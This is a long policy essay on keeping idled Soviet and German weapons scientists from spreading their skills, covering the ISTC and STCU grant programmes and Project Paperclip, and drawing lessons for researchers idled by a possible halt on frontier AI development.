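# Keeping Idled Weapons Scientists from Spreading Their Skills, and the Lessons for Frontier AI Researchers

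## Why experts without work are a proliferation risk

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and of the missiles that carry them, to states or groups that do not have them. A state that wants such weapons needs materials and equipment, which other governments can count, guard and sometimes stop at a border. It also needs people who know how to build the weapons. When a weapons programme shrinks or closes, its staff keep what they have learned, and another state may be willing to pay for it.

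Governments have tried two main remedies. After 1945, the victors over Germany hired its weapons specialists or took them by force, in part to keep them from a rival, a motive known as denial. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States, Europe, Japan and others relied mainly on redirection, which meant paying weapons experts to do civilian research, much of it through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow and a sister centre in Kyiv. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. Some people want an international agreement to stop the development of more capable AI systems, and such an agreement would put out of work the researchers who know best how to build them.

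### The Soviet weapons complex at its collapse

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that researched, developed and produced weapons of mass destruction. Officials at the two science centres estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked at these institutes when the state collapsed, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The programmes define a senior weapons scientist as someone whose own government certifies that they have significant weapons expertise. The estimate excludes thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

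Nobody had a proper count of these weapons scientists. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives 10,000 to 20,000 people at the core of weapons research in Russia alone, and another 40,000 to 50,000 with knowledge that a hostile state might want. These figures also came from the ISTC, so they are not an independent check on its other estimates.

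Other estimates depend heavily on which skill is counted. The British government, in an answer printed in Hansard (1992), estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people had some knowledge of nuclear weapons production, of whom only 2,000 to 3,000 had access to the most sensitive information. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the US Senate that nearly a million people took part in producing nuclear weapons and that one or two thousand could design them (Kosminsky, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, 1992). For biological weapons, Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999), in Issues in Science and Technology, repeats a defector's figure of about 70,000 scientists and technicians. So probably a few thousand people at most could lead the design of a nuclear bomb, and many times more could supply some useful piece of a weapons programme.

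Many of them had lived well. The Soviet state put its nuclear weapons work in closed cities, which appeared on no map and which residents needed permission to leave, and it made up for the isolation with higher pay, free housing and better food than the surrounding region had. Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, describes how those privileges all but vanished after the collapse. Orders dried up, and nuclear experts went months or longer without pay. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose 2004 lecture is the subject of the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

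The Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid* reported that top pay at a bomb-design laboratory in the Urals was less than $15 a month when the US Secretary of State visited in February 1992. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Science In Danger Of a Meltdown* put a typical starting salary for researchers that spring at about $10 a month. Years later, when Tikhonov surveyed five nuclear cities, more than 62% of employees still earned under $50 a month, and 58% of the experts had taken a second job. Dollar figures at the market exchange rate overstate the poverty somewhat, since rent and bread were cheap in rubles, but they are the right figures for judging how tempting an offer from abroad would be, because a foreign recruiter pays in dollars.

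The typical weapons scientist of the 1990s still had a job, but had little to do and was paid irregularly. The nuclear weapons institutes lost fewer people than the rest of Soviet science did. Staff at Arzamas-16, the best-known bomb laboratory, fell from about 25,000 to 20,000, according to the National Research Council. Those who did leave mostly went into business at home, as traders and managers. Russia had close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and perhaps 700,000 three years later, yet only a little over 2,000 people a year emigrated from the whole science sector in the early 1990s. The proliferation worry therefore concerns a small minority of idle experts.

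### Four routes by which skill spreads

In 1992, Western officials mostly feared that weapons scientists would emigrate to countries such as Iran or North Korea, which is the most visible way for their skills to spread. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites press reports that Iran offered former bioweapons scientists up to $5,000 a month, when even senior people were not receiving their nominal salaries of about $100. Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone. But the mass exodus that many had predicted did not happen because, according to Tucker, few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien country, even for much more money.

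An expert can also consult from home. A Russian economic weekly claimed in 1998 that a scientist at the Dubna nuclear research centre was solving problems by e-mail for Iran's Academy of Sciences for $300 to $500 each, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Expertise Being Sold for "Peanuts"*. This is only a press claim, but it is worryingly plausible, since such an arrangement needs no visa and leaves little for border guards to find.

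Experts can also spread their skills by teaching. In *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought that the problem had shifted from experts who leave to foreigners who come to learn. Their main case is a programme for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg. The Russian government shut it in July 1998 on national security grounds, after repeated American protests about training in missile technology. A teacher in this position may be doing an ordinary job and may not think of it as proliferation.

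The last route is a contract with an institute, a firm or the state itself. Parrish and Robinson report that Iraqi agents negotiated for missile technology with several Russian and Ukrainian enterprises in 1994 and 1995, and two Russian air-defence firms sent employees to Iran on falsified documents. The individual scientist has little say in such deals. A grant that makes an engineer less desperate does little if the engineer's director is selling, and a director whose institute cannot pay its heating bill has his own reasons to sell.

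The routes also differ in how much knowledge they can transfer. A scientist can e-mail a calculation or a document, but can pass on far more by spending a year teaching or working alongside others in a laboratory.

### The chain behind a harmful transfer

For one idle expert to make a difference to another state's weapons programme, five things must all hold:

1. The person has the skill. Most of the million people in Gates's larger figure knew only a fragment of the work.
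2. Someone seeks it. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Soviet bioweapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese Embassy in March 1992. He reportedly got no reply.
3. The person is willing. In 1997 an Iranian delegation made tempting proposals to Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of a Russian institute of bioorganic chemistry, and by Lipkin's account the institute turned them down.
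4. The skill can be passed on, to people who may lack the training, the language or the equipment to absorb it.
5. The recipient has the other inputs. For a nuclear bomb, Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists among other things enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can run a very large construction project.

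(The Domaradskij and Lipkin stories both come from Tucker's article.)

If any link fails, the transfer does no harm, which is a reason for some calm about large numbers of unhappy scientists. Willingness was common. In Tikhonov's survey of three missile enterprises, 21% said they would work in another country's military complex, though the question was not limited to hostile countries. Yet the book's introduction names only one known attempt by a large group of missile experts to leave, in 1992. The evidence available in 2001 does not show whether failures at other links and the Russian security services stopped most of the willing, or whether some cases went unseen.

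Halving scientists' willingness to work abroad may not halve the danger, so treating the links as probabilities and multiplying them works badly for this link. Suppose that 2,000 people have the most sensitive nuclear knowledge, the low end of the British estimate, and that one in five, or 400, would go abroad for the right offer. A programme that halves their willingness leaves 200 candidates, and a buyer with ten posts can still fill all ten. The programme still does some good, because the recruiter must approach more people, and anyone who refuses may report the approach. But where transfers are limited mainly by how many people the buyer wants, a large fall in willingness may reduce them only slightly.

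The committee that assessed the ISTC for the National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage even without a wave of emigration. Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American bomb project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union while still working in the West. He was neither idle nor poor, so a redirection grant would not have stopped him.

Different kinds of evidence test different links. Audits can check whether the money reached people with real weapons skills. Surveys measure scientists' stated willingness to share those skills. Case histories show who was buying and what they managed to build, and interviews with weapons designers help show how much of a skill one person can pass on.

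### Tacit knowledge, latent capability and breakout time

The fourth link depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned by doing, which documents do not fully convey. A baker can write down a recipe for bread but may be unable to describe how the dough feels when it is ready. The recipe is explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, following Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, defines explicit knowledge as information in words or symbols, which people can store, copy and send without ever meeting.

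Weapons work involves a great deal of tacit knowledge. In an article for The Independent, the same two researchers recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

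A buyer who has the documents may still need an idled expert's skill, which makes the expert valuable, but that skill fades without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if design work ceased and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented. On that view, time away from weapons work itself contributes to disarmament.

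Latent capability is the means to build something forbidden, held by an actor that has not built it. A country that enriches uranium for power reactors has it, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for bombs. People are part of the capability too, and experts disagree about how durable that part is. In Iran's case, the dispute is about how much of the programme was tacit, meaning skill learned through practice that is hard to write down. After the airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites, CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* held that technical knowledge does not go away and that Iran could replace its dead scientists over time. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector quoted in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, agreed about knowledge but thought that know-how "certainly can be destroyed", and that the killing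 of leading scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

Breakout time is how long an actor would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to get what the agreement forbids. Iran is again the standard example, with the forbidden item defined narrowly as enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, getting that much would have taken Iran at least a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). After Iran expanded its enrichment from 2019, the American estimate fell to as little as a week. US officials judged that if Iran had returned to the agreement's limits, its breakout time would have grown again, but to less than the original year, because Iranian engineers had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges. Inspectors can seal centrifuges or ship uranium abroad, but they can't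 remove that knowledge.

### The same question for AI

An AI halt here means an agreement to stop developing more capable general AI systems for some period. It would ban or monitor some AI research, and the people who do that research today would lose their lawful work at the frontier. They would still know a good deal that is unpublished, including algorithmic secrets, which are methods for training better models or training them with less computing. A state or firm that meant to break the agreement, or had never joined it, could hire them, consult them quietly or send students to them. If their help saved it computing power or failed attempts, its breakout time would shorten, and the other parties would have less time to notice and respond. The Iranian case suggests that the date of a halt also matters. Limits agreed later start from a larger stock of knowledge, and returning to an earlier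 ceiling on computing would not restore the earlier breakout time.

Leading AI researchers are rich, unlike the Soviet weapons scientists, who were poor. The ISTC's grants of roughly $400 to $700 a month, according to Issues in Science and Technology, were several times a Russian scientist's salary, but they would be negligible to a senior researcher at an AI company. A wealthy researcher doesn't need to work for a bad employer to feed a family, which ought to help, but small grants wouldn't retain him either. Even the Soviet scientists wanted more than money. In 1992, Yevgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of the bomb laboratory in the Urals, told visiting Americans that his staff found payments for doing nothing unacceptable, according to the Los Angeles Times. He said a specialist also needs "interesting and challenging work", and a halt would take that away from AI researchers who could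 easily afford to go without the salary.

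## How the science centres and related programmes worked

The science centres paid scientists for days worked on civilian research projects, never simply for staying away from weapons. This suited scientists who, like the bomb designers in the Urals, did not want money for doing nothing. Every project needed the consent of at least two governments, the scientists' own and one that would pay for the work.

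US Secretary of State James Baker and President Boris Yeltsin announced the plan for the Moscow centre (ISTC) in the Kremlin on 17 February 1992 (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Germany's early interest brought in the European Union, and Japan also joined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*. The four parties signed the agreement that November, but Russia's new parliament was not prepared to ratify it. Diplomats bypassed parliament with a protocol, signed in December 1993, that applied the agreement provisionally. The ISTC began funding projects in 1994 and operated under this provisional arrangement for as long as it stayed in Moscow.

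### One project, from proposal to contract

In 2000, Russian weapons scientists who wanted funding for a civilian project sent a proposal through their institute to the Russian government. The government had to approve the project and certify which team members were senior weapons scientists before any donor saw the proposal. Officials told GAO that governments approved most proposals, but the requirement still gave governments a veto over who took part. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal to the science centre, so the State Department could not reach their scientists.

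The centre's secretariat, its permanent staff, checked that each approved proposal had a work plan and forwarded it to the donors. Each donor then chose proposals for itself. Only the United States reviewed every proposal at both centres, about 1,000 a year, and it put each through three reviews.

Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments carried out the policy review as a group. They looked for conflicts with US foreign policy, such as work with institutes in Belarus, whose human rights record troubled the US government, or with institutes that had Iranian partners in sensitive fields. They also checked whether another US programme was already paying the same people.

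Advisers from the US national laboratories sent the proposal to two or three American specialists in the field for scientific review. The advisers also checked the makeup of the team. If fewer than half of its members were senior weapons scientists, the reviewers recommended rejection, so the missile team of twenty needed at least ten certified senior scientists. The rule was a compromise, because projects needed technicians and junior staff, but paying them did less to prevent proliferation than paying senior weapons scientists. The United States relaxed the rule for projects it funded jointly with another donor.

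The half rule depended on accurate certificates. The State Department could not independently check whether a named person had designed warheads, and an institute that wanted a grant had a reason to exaggerate its staff's weapons experience. The certifying government had little reason to object, because it did not pay for the project.

In the third review, reviewers considered whether the work could help anyone build a weapon. They turned down one team's proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once. The project would have used missile engineers' skills well, but releasing satellites on different paths is much the same task as releasing several warheads from a missile. This is a general difficulty with redirection, because the civilian work that best fits a weapons expert's skills often keeps those skills in practice, while a project far from weapons wastes much of what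 the expert knows. Biology was harder still, because research on defence against a disease can look very much like research on spreading it. The reviewers also weighed whether a grant might keep open a weapons institute that would otherwise have had to cut its research for lack of money.

Most proposals that passed all three reviews still got no American money. Before the Moscow board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met its criteria. It funded 31. It chose those with the most senior scientists, the best science or an institute of particular concern, so a scientifically weak project could be funded if the department was concerned enough about its institute.

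The donors' representatives on the centre's governing board then decided jointly on funding, and a member of the centre's staff worked out the contract with the team. The State Department sometimes asked for changes at this stage, such as an American collaborator, extra oversight, or a larger travel budget so that the scientists would visit the West more often. The centre released no money until its executive director had signed.

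### Twenty dollars a day

Senior weapons scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, for project work. That was at least five times the average wage for all workers in Russia (then about $4 a day) and at least ten times the average in Ukraine (about $2). Most employees in the nuclear cities that Tikhonov surveyed would have earned more from three days at this rate than from a month's salary.

The centres counted 220 days as a full working year and allowed nobody to claim more, so the most a person could earn from them was about $4,400 to $4,800 a year. Few people earned close to that, because most worked on their projects part-time.

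The centre paid the money directly into each scientist's personal bank account, so a director could not withhold it or spend it on heating. This mattered in a country where institutes had gone months without paying their staff. The institute received a separate payment for overheads such as electricity and heat, capped at 10% of the project's cost. By 2012 the ISTC had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). The average project therefore cost a little over $310,000 and could give its institute at most about $31,000. The cap protected the scientists' share, but it left the programme with little to offer a director who was considering selling the institute's technology abroad.

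Grants also covered computers, chemicals and glassware, and travel to international conferences. Many of these scientists had spent their careers in secret laboratories and had never met their foreign counterparts. Meeting colleagues from the West could give them other places to look for work when their grants ended.

The centre's accountants checked a project's quarterly financial report before each payment. Projects could last from six months to more than three years, and at least once during each project the centre's staff spent a day at the institute, interviewing scientists in confidence and comparing their timesheets with the accounts. The institute had 20 to 35 days' notice of the visit.

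The contract did not require scientists to give up weapons work. A scientist could work on a cancer drug for the ISTC one day and a Russian warhead the next, and the centre had no right to ask about the warhead. The Russian government would hardly have agreed to stricter terms, because it still had a nuclear arsenal to maintain. The grants paid for part of a scientist's time and gave them a reason to stay in their home country, but the centres could verify only the time spent on their projects.

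### Who paid

Between 1994 and March 2001, donors put $328.5 million into projects at the two centres. The breakdown below uses GAO's figures and combines the two lines of American funding.

| Source, in millions of dollars | Both centres | Moscow centre | Kyiv centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 159.3 | 126.6 | 32.7 |
| European Union | 104.6 | 98.3 | 6.3 |
| Japan | 37.1 | 36.4 | 0.7 |
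| Norway, South Korea, Switzerland | 16.3 | 16.2 | 0.1 |
| Private companies | 9.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Canada | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| All sources | 328.5 | 283.2 | 45.3 |

Running the two centres cost about $6.3 million in 2001, on top of the project money. The United States paid roughly a third of the Moscow centre's running costs and three quarters of the Kyiv centre's. These sums were small compared with defence budgets. Project funding averaged less than $50 million a year over seven years, although Western governments described the problem as one of the gravest of the decade.

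Some of the money came through the ISTC's partner programme, under which companies, government agencies and charities could pay Russian institutes for research they wanted done. The centre handled the contracts, customs clearance and intellectual property. By the National Research Council's figures, American agencies spent about $122 million as partners on 207 life-science projects in Russia, nearly twice the $64 million that the State Department spent there on ordinary life-science grants. The Defense Department was the largest of these partners, followed by Health and Human Services and Agriculture.

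Partners were attracted to the ISTC partly because money sent through it was exempt from Russian taxes and customs duties. Expert evaluations also found that this money achieved more than money distributed by Russian organisations. The ISTC itself supplied the information for this account. But a partner chooses a project for its results, and presumably cares less than a donor about whether half the team once built weapons.

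### The Kyiv centre and the Energy Department's programmes

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine signed the agreement for the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) in 1993, and it began funding projects in 1995. The European Union replaced Sweden in 1998. The founders copied the Moscow centre's design almost completely, with a governing board that approved projects, an executive director and a secretariat. Most managers came from the donor countries, and local specialists ran the projects day to day. The main differences were that the Kyiv centre had about a sixth of the Moscow centre's project money and that the United States provided 72% of it, compared with 45% in Moscow. In 2000 the Kyiv centre worked in Ukraine, Georgia and Uzbekistan, while the Moscow centre covered Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic.

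The US Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, had two further programmes. Both tried to address the problem that research grants end.

The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention also paid scientists directly for peaceful research, but aimed from the start at products that a company could sell. If a product succeeded, its sales would pay the scientists' salaries and the government could stop funding them. The science centres treated commercial success as welcome but secondary. State Department officials pointed out that few research projects anywhere lead to a product, and that political and economic uncertainty in Russia and Ukraine deterred foreign investors. The Energy Department had to attract the same investors, and by December 2000 it had obligated about $110 million to the programme. In practice the schemes overlapped, and the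 Energy Department used nearly $9 million from this programme to fund 13 of the ISTC's life-science projects in Russia.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to create non-military jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities and to help Russia shrink its weapons complex faster. It paid no scientists directly. This approach makes sense for a town with a single employer, where a physicist who loses a laboratory post has nowhere else to work locally. It also went further than the science centres, since an institute could take ISTC grants for years without closing a single weapons department. But the new jobs might go to any resident, so the spending was less targeted at people with dangerous skills. The initiative was also small, with about $16 million obligated by the end of 2000.

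### A visa instead of a grant

Congress also tried denial on a small scale. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of October 1992 let up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union, not counting their families, settle in the United States without the job offer that such immigrants normally needed. Applicants had to have expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, or be working on such projects. The law ran for four years, and in 2002 Congress revived it and raised the limit to 950.

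A scientist who moves to America permanently is a more certain gain for non-proliferation than one who spends a few months a year on a grant in Moscow, but 750 visas would have covered at most 2.5% of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists. The law also conflicted with one of the ISTC's aims, which was to keep Russian scientific talent in Russia. No Russian government would have opened its weapons institutes to a centre it saw as a recruiting office, so with a large visa programme the donors could have lost the access they needed to redirect weapons scientists to civilian work.

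### Why Russia left

Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first executive director, expected the centre to last ten years. In *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center* (2012), he describes the early 2000s as a time of euphoria, with an annual budget above $70 million by 2001 and several hundred institutions waiting for decisions on their proposals. Contributions for projects began to fall in 2003, and a few key officials in Russia began to question whether the country needed the centre. By 2006, government spokesmen were saying its work was finished.

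The centre's tax exemption was contentious by then. At a board meeting in December 2008, the other members asked Russia to confirm it, but Russia gave only an oral assurance, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Moscow, *ISTC Governing Board in Moscow Approves Statement on Transformation*. President Dmitry Medvedev signed the decree on Russia's withdrawal on 11 August 2010, and Russia formally notified its partners in July 2011.

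The decree came without an explanation, so the reasons must be inferred from what officials said around that time. Lisa Bergstrom gives several in *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, published by WMD Junction. Russian security agencies feared that the centre exposed military and commercial secrets. Most Soviet-era weapons scientists had died or retired, and Russia was spending more on science than in the 1990s. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that coordinated Russia's part in the centre, now competed with companies from the donor countries to sell reactors abroad.

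Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was probably that nobody senior in Moscow wanted to look after the ISTC any more. Rosatom had inherited the job from the old atomic energy ministry and found it an unprofitable distraction. Bergstrom adds that the Academy of Sciences, the natural replacement, showed little interest and lacked access to sensitive sites. The two accounts are compatible. The security services had always disliked a foreign-funded office with a view into weapons institutes, but in the 1990s the money was reason enough to overrule them. Once Russia could pay its own scientists, it had much less reason to tolerate the office.

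Schweitzer also blames the donors. In his book on the centre, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, he argues that the United States and its partners should have changed their donor-recipient approach as Russia recovered. A speaker at a National Academies meeting had similarly said that assistance was the wrong basis for scientific work with Russia, and that Russians resented stop-and-go American funding, unfair terms on intellectual property and a lack of respect for their abilities.

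The criticism is fair. By the mid-2000s the donors wanted Russia to pay more of the cost of projects while the centre kept its old course and its tax privileges, which was unattractive to Russia. Schweitzer includes himself among those who found it easier to carry on than to rethink. But a more equal partnership probably would not have saved the Moscow office, because it would still have needed a Russian ministry's support and would still have brought foreigners into weapons institutes.

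Russia's withdrawal was slow. It left the future of some 342 projects uncertain for nine months, according to Bergstrom. In December 2010 the funding governments said that Russia would have to stay until at least the end of 2014 for the projects to finish properly, according to the ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* (2010). Russia agreed in June 2011 to let every project with approved funding run to completion. The Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015, and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. The centre's documents on its work in Russia went to two Russian archives, one of them the state archive for scientific and technical records, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Unless the donors kept copies, anyone tracing what became of the Russian participants now has to ask the Russian government for these records.

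### The two centres today

The ISTC now operates under a new treaty, the Agreement Continuing the International Science and Technology Center, which its members signed in Astana in December 2015. Its members include the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Kazakhstan, Armenia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. In *Kazakhstan*, its executive director, Angelieva (2025), reports that the centre has funded more than 4,700 projects and 85,000 scientists since its founding, with about $1.5 billion in funding. The National Research Council counted about 74,000 participants by 2012. If the two counts are comparable, the great majority of the people the centre has paid joined while it was based in Moscow.

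The ISTC has moved far from its original work with idled weapons scientists and has become a regional body for research and security training. A weapons scientist who was 40 when the Soviet Union collapsed is now about 75. The ISTC reported that in December 2025 its board approved a 2026 budget, without announcing the amount, and three projects funded by Japan. One studies how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination in Kazakhstan, and the other two, in Tajikistan and Armenia, look for cleaner ways to make hydrogen. In November 2026 the centre helped to run a conference in Bishkek on diseases that pass from animals to people.

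The STCU still has its headquarters in Kyiv, with branch offices in Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan. Over three decades it has put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). Its board approved $16.2 million for 2025 at a meeting in Moldova that September, which American representatives attended. The centre has recently trained medical staff in Baku to treat victims of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, and has looked for ways to support Ukrainian scientists displaced by the Russian invasion. In 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry accused the centre of channelling grants to Pentagon research on biological weapons. The centre and Western governments rejected the accusation.

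On 7 January 2026, four months after the Moldova meeting, President Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the STCU. The White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the centre among 66 bodies that US agencies must take immediate steps to leave. Because the memorandum is an instruction to American officials and not a notice to the other parties, it establishes the decision to leave but not the date on which membership ended. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* (2026) reported doubts about whether a president can leave such bodies without Congress. The European Union remains a donor, but the STCU has depended on American money more than the ISTC ever did.

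The ISTC is not on the list. Two weeks before the memorandum, the ISTC (2025) announced that it was carrying out a State Department project to install a classroom simulator of a small nuclear reactor at an institute in Almaty, and by late 2026 American and Kazakh officials had opened the classroom together. The same memorandum left Trump's review of other international organisations open, so the United States could still withdraw from the ISTC. As of December 2026, the United States has ordered its withdrawal from the Kyiv centre but still works through the ISTC in Astana.

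## Case histories: German specialists after 1945 and the experts other states gained

The 750 visas that Congress offered to Soviet scientists in 1992 had a much larger precedent. In 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France occupied a country whose engineers led the world in rockets and some kinds of aircraft, and each of the four took what it could. They began with machines and documents. American teams alone screened about 3 billion pages from German factories and institutes, according to the historian Douglas O'Reagan, who wrote *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019). But the Allies repeatedly found that they could not use a German technique from reports alone and had to work for a long time with the Germans who knew it, so they competed for the people as well.

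### Overcast and Paperclip

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up Project Overcast on 20 July 1945. Its stated purpose was to bring German specialists to the United States to help shorten the war against Japan, which surrendered less than four weeks later. The military kept the programme anyway. After public protests over employing former enemies, it renamed the programme Paperclip in March 1946, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*.

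The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, a small office under the Joint Chiefs, compiled the dossiers and ran the programme. It started with people who had worked on aircraft and rockets, because the United States was behind in both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists* recounts that American forces led in radar and encryption, but had no jet fighter in service until just after the Pacific war, and that none of the Allies could match German rocketry. The best-known recruits were Wernher von Braun and the team behind the V-2 missile. Judging by a sample of 128, about two thirds of the recruits were aerospace specialists. The rest worked on things like lenses, crystals, semiconductors and clocks.

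The early recruits came for a limited time and without their families. They had no visas, so the military kept them in custody. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) describes one of them, Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer who had worked on fuses for the German forces and signed a contract with the US Army Signal Corps in March 1947. An officer reported regularly on his work and behaviour, and investigators checked his private letters. In May 1949, after he had passed this probation, the Army sent him with an escort to Niagara Falls, where he crossed into Canada and came back as a legal immigrant. He became a citizen in 1954 and ended his career running a laboratory with 400 staff.

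Contracts, residence, promotion and money kept people like Ziegler in America. By the 1950s the Signal Corps could offer a young physicist far more than he would earn in West Germany, and American industry paid even better. In 1952 the semiconductor physicist Kurt Lehovec left the Signal Corps for a private company, where he later patented a method that became important to integrated circuits. The Army lost him, but he was still in the United States, so his move did not give his skills to another state.

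The usual figure for Paperclip, about 1,600 people, is probably too high. A National Security Archive briefing paper gives at least 1,600, but that includes dependents. The National Archives' *Interagency Working Group (IWG)* describes a series of more than 1,500 personnel files, but Hagmann points out that some of these belong to people who came by another route or never left Europe. In a sample of more than 220 files, 128 people had immigrated under Paperclip or its successors. If that share holds for all of the roughly 1,700 files, the total is between 900 and 1,000. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates about 900 from Germany and Austria. By the end of 1952, 642 specialists of all nationalities had arrived.

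### How far denial was the motive

At first the Americans mainly wanted to use the Germans' knowledge. Denying them to others became an official aim of Paperclip only in 1946, after attempts to do this inside Germany had gone badly. On 17 July General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Europe, recommended that the Army stop attempting denial within its own zones and move the important specialists abroad with their families. The reply, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC 257 File*, was that Washington was considering expanding Paperclip "to provide also for denial". The expansion would allow up to 1,000 Germans in the United States at a time, and they could stay longer and bring their families. Washington then adopted the policy and relaxed its immigration controls.

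The Soviet Union was the main rival for German specialists, though American officials also worried about losing them to France, according to National Geographic's *Operation Paperclip*. *Intelligence Value of German Scientists in the Atomic Energy Field*, an early memorandum in the CIA's files, describes the policy up to then as denying German talent to potential enemies and using it for the United States and its friends.

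In *German Scientists* (1950), an internal CIA memorandum, a division head called the American programme to deny German scientists to the Soviet Union "almost a complete failure". He named a dozen physicists and chemists who were already in the Soviet Union and probably working on atomic energy. The Americans had listed the scientists they wanted to keep and had offered jobs, extra rations and reopened laboratories in Germany, but they had no firm policy, and their own immigration rules hindered the effort.

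His best example is the Austrian physicist Josef Schintlmeister, who worked in the Soviet atomic programme. Shortly after the 1946 change of policy, he came to the American zone to recruit colleagues for the Soviets. Although he was in their zone, the Americans could not make him a firm offer of employment. They considered kidnapping him or compromising him in Soviet eyes, but in the end he went back to Russia. The official concluded that closing the zonal borders was "doomed to failure" unless the scientists had real scientific and economic reasons to stay in or come to the West.

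This judgement is useful because it comes from someone with no obvious reason to flatter the programme. But it concerns atomic energy, where the Soviets had reached many of the leading people first. A list of those who went east also cannot show how many others stayed because of an American offer. The Americans did much better in rocketry, partly because von Braun's group had chosen to surrender to them.

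A specialist hired mainly for denial might have no work to do. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, arrived in New York with her husband in June 1953. The programme lodged them in a hotel on Broadway, in military custody, while its agents looked for an employer. Most government laboratories were not interested or expected delays over her security clearance. The agents wrote to more than 20 large companies, and after six months she got a job at Monsanto, a chemical company. In 1949 American officials had also listed Austrians whose return to Austria they wanted to prevent "at all costs". The list included the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, even though all three had been living elsewhere for years.

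Moving an expert to America did not stop other people who handled secrets from leaking them. In 1967 a US court sent William Whalen, a former director of the agency that ran Paperclip, to prison for passing military secrets to the Soviet Union.

### What happened to the Nazi records

American investigators checked each recruit's criminal record and political past, but Nazi Party membership did not disqualify anyone. Ziegler left for the United States while a German denazification court was still considering his case, and the court dropped it because he was absent.

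Some of the specialists had much worse records. Georg Rickhey had been an official at the underground V-2 factory at Nordhausen, which used concentration camp prisoners as slave labour. He arrived in the United States in 1946 and left the next year to stand trial for war crimes before an American tribunal, which acquitted him. Walter Schreiber, who had been instrumental in medical experiments on camp prisoners, fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column exposed him. Arthur Rudolph, a V-2 engineer, stayed until 1984, when the Justice Department discovered his part in persecuting prisoners at Nordhausen.

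Historians disagree about how much of this was deceit. Brian Crim argues in *Our Germans* (2018) that the agency whitewashed the records of Nazis and war criminals and misled other parts of the government about what its investigators had found. John Gimbel's *German Scientists, United States Denazification Policy, and the "Paperclip Conspiracy"* (1990) attacked journalists' earlier and stronger claim that the military brought in people with serious Nazi records illegally, against the president's orders. The two historians' positions are compatible, since officials can clean up files even when the policy is loose.

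Trying to deny specialists to the Soviet Union made this problem worse. An employer who needs a good engineer can reject one with a bad past and hire another, but hiring someone else doesn't help a government that wants to keep a particular man from working for Moscow. The more useful he would be to the Soviets, the stronger the case for overlooking his past.

### The Soviet removal of October 1946

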